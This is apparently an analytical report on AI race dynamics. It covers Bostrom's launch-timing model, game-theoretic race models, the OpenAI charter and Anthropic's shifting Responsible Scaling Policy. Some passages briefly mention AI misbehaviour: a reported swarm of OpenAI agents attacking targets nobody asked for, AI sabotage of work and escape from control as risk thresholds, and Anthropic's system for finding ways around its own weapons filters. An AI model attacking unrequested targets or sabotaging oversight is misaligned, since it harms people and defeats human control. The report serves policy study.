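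Häggström takes the essay's closing sentence, "We have no time to lose", as a sign of recklessness, but in an essay about risks it could equally be a call to prepare for them. He also fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to go faster, though he offers no evidence that it has.

No company or government is known to have adopted a formal timing model. One obstacle is that such a model needs the current risk of catastrophe and the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and nobody can measure either. Another is that companies release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, rather than launching once. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same trade-offs should still apply. They may, but a formula that gives one launch date is hard to turn into a rule for a series of releases.

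### Whether the paper is fit to guide a society

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. He compared its moral standpoint to that of a person who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He called this a fine premise for fiction but no basis for a society's decisions. He also objected that the paper repeatedly states conclusions without the condition they depend on. For example, it presents surgery as the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, but the analogy holds only if one sets future generations aside.

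Bostrom replied that the restriction was in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and that working out what follows from a respectable moral position is normal practice in philosophy. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He said it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence over a decision, and that it would then help to know which choices it would support. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had used an impersonal standard, which is even further from how governments behave.

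In the dispute about governments, the critic gave the paper's standpoint its best test by asking readers to imagine that everyone in the world becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, but in Bostrom's model it is no loss, because no existing person loses a year of life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on services for people alive today, and often leave their successors with large debts.

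Both observations seem right, and together they suggest that most people give future generations some weight, but much less than they give their own. The version of the model in which people sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy is closer to that attitude than either of Bostrom's papers. It implies a much longer wait than the 2026 paper does, although the figure of a tenth is a guess.

The same critic also objected, unfairly, that by the model's reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous hope of immortality. Under the model, giving up 40 ordinary years for a chance at 1,400 is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 3%. A generation with a one-in-a-thousand chance could expect only 1.4 years from the gamble, so it should decline.

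In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, which raises a harder problem. A commenter described a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Under the first model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find it monstrous, though it is arguably the better of the two because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say his model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable", because it shows only that life expectancy rises. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chances.

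That reply guards against the worst reading of the paper's most striking number, but it is also a concession that a rise in life expectancy can't settle whether to launch. The model leaves out rights, fairness and consent, which have to be considered separately. Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never asks whether the patients have agreed to the surgery.

Other commenters questioned the list of outcomes. In the models, death is the worst outcome, but a system that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Adding that possibility would lower the tolerable risk, perhaps by a lot. Several people also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom does consider a medical breakthrough that arrives without superintelligence, and finds that such a breakthrough would justify longer waits. If people became confident that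 ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results don't account for it.

Häggström wrote that the prospect of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. He pointed out that in some cases it recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom. It does, but only if safety research makes no progress and people don't discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, it recommends never launching in the same case. He also described the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and disown the conclusion when someone objects.

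The researcher Jan Kulveit made a milder version of that charge. He thought the calculation ignored much of what living people want, such as for the world not to end. He also expected readers to repeat the surgery metaphor and the nautical slogan without their conditions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said the same had happened to much of his other work, and that he had no particular talent for staying on message. Clark's headline, "so we should go for it", is the kind of summary Kulveit expected.

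## If we do not build it, someone else will

A timing model has a single decision-maker, who can wait for as long as waiting pays. Real developers have competitors, and one that waits may only be letting somebody else launch first. The counterfactual argument turns this into a reason to act: building a dangerous technology is justified because someone worse would otherwise build it. Founders have used it to start AI companies, and governments have used it to resist slowing them down. It needs four premises:

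1. Someone is going to build the technology soon, whatever the newcomer does.
2. The newcomer will be safer than whoever it displaces.
3. Its arrival will not speed up the race much.
4. It will stay safer when the competition gets fierce.

The philosopher Bernard Williams published a well-known example of this argument in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the research along faster. Williams did not dispute that the consequences favoured taking the job, but he thought it was wrong to consider only consequences and ignore George's integrity. George would keep the keener chemist out by taking the only vacancy, whereas a careful company that enters the AI field usually does not displace a careless one, because the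 number of companies is not fixed.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a careless company is certain to build general AI and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it does. A careful company then enters, with a 30% chance of building it first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk falls from 20% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. But if the competition makes the careless company hurry, and its risk rises to 25%, the total becomes 20.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The benefit of entering disappears once the careless company's risk reaches about 24%, so a fairly small change in its behaviour can cancel that benefit.

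### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competitors might push one another. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
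- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

The variable *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable *µ* sets how much skill matters. When *µ* is small, a team gains more by dropping precautions than by being skilled.

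If two teams are both totally safe, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while the other stays totally safe, it wins 59.5% of the time, so its chance of a safe victory is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54%. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut precautions, until both reach 0.5. If one team then went down to 0.4 alone, its chance of winning would rise to 59.5%, but its chance of a safe victory would fall from 25% to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 24%. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team's chance of a safe victory has halved without giving either an advantage over the other.

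When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1 (total safety). The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with *µ* still set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
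| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

An extra team raises the risk in every column, and less enmity between teams lowers it. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

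More teams can make the race safer in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. Armstrong and colleagues still thought dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge.

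The model makes several simplifying assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes one race, with one winner and no second chances. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. The paper proposes that firms promise to share extraordinary profits if they win. This would reduce enmity, because a firm that will get part of the prize has less reason to fear losing.

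*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model than Armstrong and colleagues', in which teams hold back for fear of their own accidents. In the 2025 model, each player expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so the players race however large that loss is. A real company that believes the technology is coming anyway likewise has no reason to wait, because it expects the danger to arrive regardless. If enough developers hold this belief, their own work will bring the technology about.

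### An entrant that never cuts corners

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same motives, whereas the counterfactual argument is about a team with better motives. Their equations can be applied to an extreme case, in which one team is as capable as the others but always keeps its safety at 1. In the next table, *µ* and *e* stay at 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and the ordinary teams adjust their safety in response.

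| Who is racing | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| One ordinary team and the safe team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams and the safe team | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |

If the safe team takes the place of an ordinary one, as George would, the gain is very large. The remaining ordinary team can raise its own safety to 0.82 because its rival is slow, and it wins two-thirds of the time. If the safe team joins as a third competitor, it wins fewer than 4% of the races and achieves almost nothing. The other two still compete with each other, and they lower their safety slightly, to 0.48, which cancels the small benefit. An entrant that starts out safe and then behaves like everyone else raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

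Anyone defending entry therefore needs at least one further assumption. Anthropic has relied on two. One is that the careful team is much more capable than its rivals, so it often wins despite its precautions. The other is that the team changes how its rivals behave in a way the model doesn't include.

### Altman's email

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", organised through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. He promised to comply with all regulation and support it aggressively. Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation".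 The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

In the email, Altman states the first premise and implies the second. He does not discuss whether a new laboratory would make Google hurry. In June, he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement", but in later emails the founders wrote more about who would control AI than about accidents. Musk feared what he called the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014. The founders' first answer was to spread the technology widely through open research. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that openness might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

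OpenAI began competing with DeepMind almost immediately. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward humanity winning. On 11 December, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI large counteroffers. OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. By February Musk was writing that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

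In 2017, during a dispute over who would run OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. They wrote that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. The case for building AI before someone less trustworthy does assumes that founders can reliably judge their own trustworthiness, and within two years OpenAI's founders disagreed about one another's. Even honest would-be founders face the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of them will go ahead because any of them can act alone.

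Musk and Altman had both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has a boxed account of the race model, so they had come across its warning about extra teams before they founded OpenAI. But the email shows no sign of the model, and arms dealers used the same reasoning long before the model existed, so the email counts only as resembling it.

### The promise to stop and assist

Three years later OpenAI put the warning into its charter, writing that it was concerned about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

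This is nearly what Armstrong and colleagues recommended. A merger reduces the race from three teams to two, which in their example lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. The charter gives the same reason as the race model, and at least Altman knew the book that describes it, so the model's influence on the clause is traceable. The clause is also an unusual promise for a company, and it improves on the model in one respect, because the model shows that mergers help but gives no one a reason to agree to one in advance.

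OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist that project instead. This is a weak decision rule because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and a company that believes it is leading never has to act on the commitment. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It also commits OpenAI to being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI could follow that second commitment for years before the first one applied.

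The charter's merger clause was first tested in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the account in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *New Yorker* profile of Altman. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, ranked keeping the clause first on a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to the profile, Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and he doesn't remember the exchange.

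In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the charter clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome, but did not mention Microsoft's power over mergers. In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". The *New Yorker* pointed out that this was arguably the moment the clause had been written for, but there is no public record of OpenAI ever applying it. According to Tech Brew, insiders say that the charter no longer guides the company.

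In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI. Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they omit the 2018 charter's promise to step aside for a rival that is ahead. Instead, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could be more useful than the old promise because it doesn't depend on the rival being ahead, but it commits the company to very little. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

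### Anthropic's calculated bet

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. The company makes its version of the argument in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, had quoted a version of the passage in December 2025 and was unimpressed, pointing to Anthropic's work with the American military. The commenter thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology to themselves.

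Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic considers the building of powerful AI unavoidable. That fairly describes how the company acts, but in its written argument Anthropic only states what follows if powerful AI is unavoidable. The company also concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

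The best defence of the bet is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). It compares the total risk from AI with and without Anthropic, which is the comparison the argument requires. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and other companies copy them. He says he is not trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. One method is to ask recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

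The race model leaves out the influence a safe developer can have on its competitors. Its teams care only about winning and surviving, so a safe competitor can't shame them, share a technique with them or hire away their staff. There is some outside evidence that this influence exists. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks by the following May. However, government pressure contributed to this, and Anthropic itself moved away from fixed limits in 2026.

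A careful developer can also do some good by being first. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company gave leading cybersecurity firms a chance to repair them. A less scrupulous company with the same model might have sold it to anyone. The head start lasts only until someone else has a similar model, but people whose systems were repaired in time still benefited.

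Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic was once more careful about accelerating the field. It had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023 it explained that it had delayed the release until the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. Anthropic can no longer say that it is merely keeping up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

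There is little doubt that Anthropic's entry sped up AI development, since Amodei concedes it himself. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames their split for a race towards ever more powerful models. The size of the effect is hard to establish, because we cannot observe the same decade without Anthropic, and cheaper computing and Google's money would have driven progress anyway.

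A stronger criticism is that each new company has added a competitor without displacing the existing ones. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google, Amodei and his colleagues left to start Anthropic because they distrusted Altman, and Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI. In the hypothetical race that the race model describes, with *µ* and *e* at 1 and no team's capability known, the risk rises from zero with one team to 50% with two, 67% with three and 75% with four.

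A company's good intentions may also not last once it falls behind in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence for this. A company that joins a race in order to be the careful one should therefore expect to be least careful when it is behind, which is also when it has the least influence over others. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment depends on the judgment of people who would lose a great deal of money by reaching that conclusion.

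### The same argument between countries

Governments use the same argument, with a rival state in place of a rival company. In summer 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way and that his company would need billions in federal money to match it, according to the *New Yorker* account that thezvi quotes. When asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things," and offered to send some later, but never did. According to the same account, OpenAI executives also considered starting a race themselves by making countries compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, then its policy director, called the aim "basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which refusing to pay would become dangerous for any one country. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan, and the company dropped it after several employees talked of quitting.

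In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body created by Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AGI the first recommendation in its annual report. It asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. The recommendation contains no estimate of how close China was to AGI, or guidance on what the programme should do if the system proved unsafe. This report rates the link to decision-theoretic arguments about AI as resemblance, since fear of a rival's weapon is a much older motive than anything in the AI literature.

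The original Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for this argument. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly all of his colleagues carried on, so the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

Altman now presents the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian states, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, while Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the race model, this is a claim about enmity. At the maximum value of 1, an American would consider a safe Chinese AI as bad as a disaster, and if the disaster is human extinction, very few people believe that. Someone who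 expects a permanent world tyranny might come close to 1, because Bostrom classes such an outcome with extinction. With two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, and *µ* at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

The best-known answer to the commission came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that if the United States tried to build a system that could dominate its rivals, or that might escape control and kill everyone, a threatened state would sabotage the project before it succeeded. That state could begin with spying, then covertly attack the software or the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to bid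 for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

Unlike the commission, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny the first premise, that someone else will build it, because they think states can stop one another. But their scheme relies on each side knowing how far the other has got, and in the race model that knowledge makes leaders cut corners. It also needs sabotage to work in time. A dangerous training run is harder to identify than a missile silo, because from outside it may look like any other large job in a data centre, and a state that guesses wrong could attack a nuclear power without cause. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted the United States to keep competing by building up its own chip manufacturing and military AI. Three months after they proposed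 this, Wang went to Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory.

President Trump made a conditional version of the national argument in early November 2026, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Taken as a rule, this makes the acceptable amount of safety depend on the size of the lead. A test that delays a model by three months would be acceptable with a year's lead but not with a month's, however dangerous the model is. Nobody has said how to measure the lead or what counts as "far". Still, if China's leaders felt the same way, both countries could accept guardrails that bound them equally.

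### Agreeing to slow down

Whether such an agreement would last depends on how great the danger is. The theory behind the experiment on falling behind considers two players who each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Both play unsafe if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and both play safe if it is above 92%. In between, either pattern is stable because each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but in that middle range the claim that someone else will build it anyway helps determine which pattern the players settle into. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

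Company leaders began to talk this way in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

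Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days. Their responses are in tension with the counterfactual argument, because companies had said for years that they could not slow down while their rivals would not. But agreeing in public is easy, and none of the companies stopped training models. Karpf objects to the industry setting its own pace at all. He thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation has always shaped what companies find profitable.

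American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's remark that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof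 of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Companies that race can say that the law forbids them to do anything else, and only a government can remove that excuse.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the compact could build on the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

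Burnham's proposal responds to the counterfactual argument by trying to make its first premise, that someone else will go ahead, false. As announced, it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI or penalize breaking the agreement. Independent checks would be the most valuable part, because a government that can see its rival keeping to the rules has less reason to cut its own precautions. Reports of accidents should make everyone more careful, but reports of progress could make them less careful, as in the race model.

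Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. Companies in Britain will therefore have no new AI law until other countries agree on principles, which is a milder form of Trump's condition.

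## From fixed safety thresholds to marginal risk: Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic originally promised to put safeguards on its models regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it made part of that promise depend on what its rivals do, much as Trump's guardrails depend on what China does. Anthropic published both rules and its reasons for the change, so its Responsible Scaling Policy shows unusually clearly how arguments about risk become written rules.

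### A threshold, a safeguard and a pause

Under an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires, and agrees to stop if a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

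Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, if a model could help people with modest skills make a biological weapon, ASL-3 required defences against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

A company can follow a rule like this without estimating the probability of catastrophe, the value of the model's benefits or what rivals will do, all of which it would need to estimate to judge each launch by expected value. Suppose that launching without a safeguard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. Waiting three months for a safeguard that removes the danger costs $1 billion, so the company should wait. But managers who put the chance at 1 in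 5,000 would calculate an expected loss of only $400 million and launch.

A fixed rule stops them whether or not they are right about the 1 in 5,000, and if they are right, it wastes $600 million. The rule is worth having if the company trusts the judgement it makes in advance more than the one it will make just before a launch. A rule also lets outsiders know what to expect, which they can't know from a private calculation.

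In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the original rule pushed its staff to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped shape them.

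The thresholds were less successful. Anthropic had hoped that companies and governments would agree to act when a model crossed one, but it often could not tell whether a model had. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. Because it was uncertain about the risk, however, it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

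The threshold for automating AI research raised the same difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original if-then commitments |
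| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from the threshold; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; adds marginal-risk analysis |
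| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives Anthropic's trust a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; changes who sees the full risk reports |

Version 2.2 shows that the early rule was less fixed than it seemed. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3. It reasoned sensibly that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. But since Anthropic could amend its own rule in the month the rule took effect, it was bound mainly by its reputation.

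### The collective-action argument

Anthropic explains in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its earlier commitments limited the absolute risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company pauses to add safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

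This reasoning is close to that of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that keeps its precautions usually loses. Anthropic does not cite that model, and economists had described collective-action problems long before anyone applied them to AI, so this report rates the link as a resemblance.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. Washington had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND says a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic declined to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. It instead divided its safeguards into those it would implement alone and those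 it thought the whole industry should implement.

| If AI can | Anthropic plans to | Every leading developer should show that |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its protections at ASL-3 or better | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same holds for well-funded teams, including those that might steal the model |
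| Sabotage important work from the inside | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's alignment and report the findings | Neither hostile states nor insiders can use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

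The middle column lists work that Anthropic will do, and the right-hand column lists results that developers should achieve. The old policy had promised a result, which was to keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic still expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. Its promise is weakest for the most powerful systems, those that greatly speed up research, because it says it cannot guarantee safety there on its own.

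Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, to keep up the internal pressure that the old rule had supplied. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success. The goal was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. A goal this specific is easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, though meeting it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small.

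### Risks that benefits can justify

Version 3.0 requires a public risk report every three to six months. Each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This has the basic form of an expected-value judgement. It is broader in scope than American cost-benefit analysis, because Anthropic says it is aiming for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". But Anthropic doesn't commit to estimating either side in numbers, or to naming a probability of catastrophe that would be too high.

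It also does not specify the alternative to going ahead, which can matter as much as the probability. Suppose a new model would bring its users $50 billion of benefits a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth 5,000 lives, so on this arithmetic a year's use would justify up to a 1 in 1.6 million risk of killing all eight billion people. But if the company could instead release the model six weeks later with better safeguards, releasing it today gains only six weeks of benefits. That would justify an extra risk of only about 1 in 14 million. A report that counts the full year's benefits in this case would overstate the justifiable risk about ninefold.

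In a cost-benefit analysis, a company can also estimate the benefits more easily than the risks. Customers pay for the benefits, so the company has sales figures for them, but it has to estimate the chance of catastrophe by judgement, with all the weaknesses of P(doom).

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk one developer's system adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Whether a low marginal risk is a good excuse depends on the danger.

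Suppose five companies each run a system that has an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one company withdrew, the chance would be 7.8%, so its system adds 1.8 percentage points, almost the full 2%. The company can therefore hardly use the carelessness of the other four as an excuse for the risk it creates.

Now suppose a terrorist group needs a model's help to make a pathogen, and has a 5% chance of succeeding if it gets that help. All five companies release a model that would help. If one company added perfect safeguards, the risk would not change, because the group would use another company's model. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, but together they have created a 5% risk of disaster. If they all relied on marginal risk to decide, none would have a reason to reduce that risk.

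Anthropic does not separate the two cases, but it does make the argument harder to use. When it considers the risk from the whole industry to be high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what good comes from keeping its models available or advancing them further
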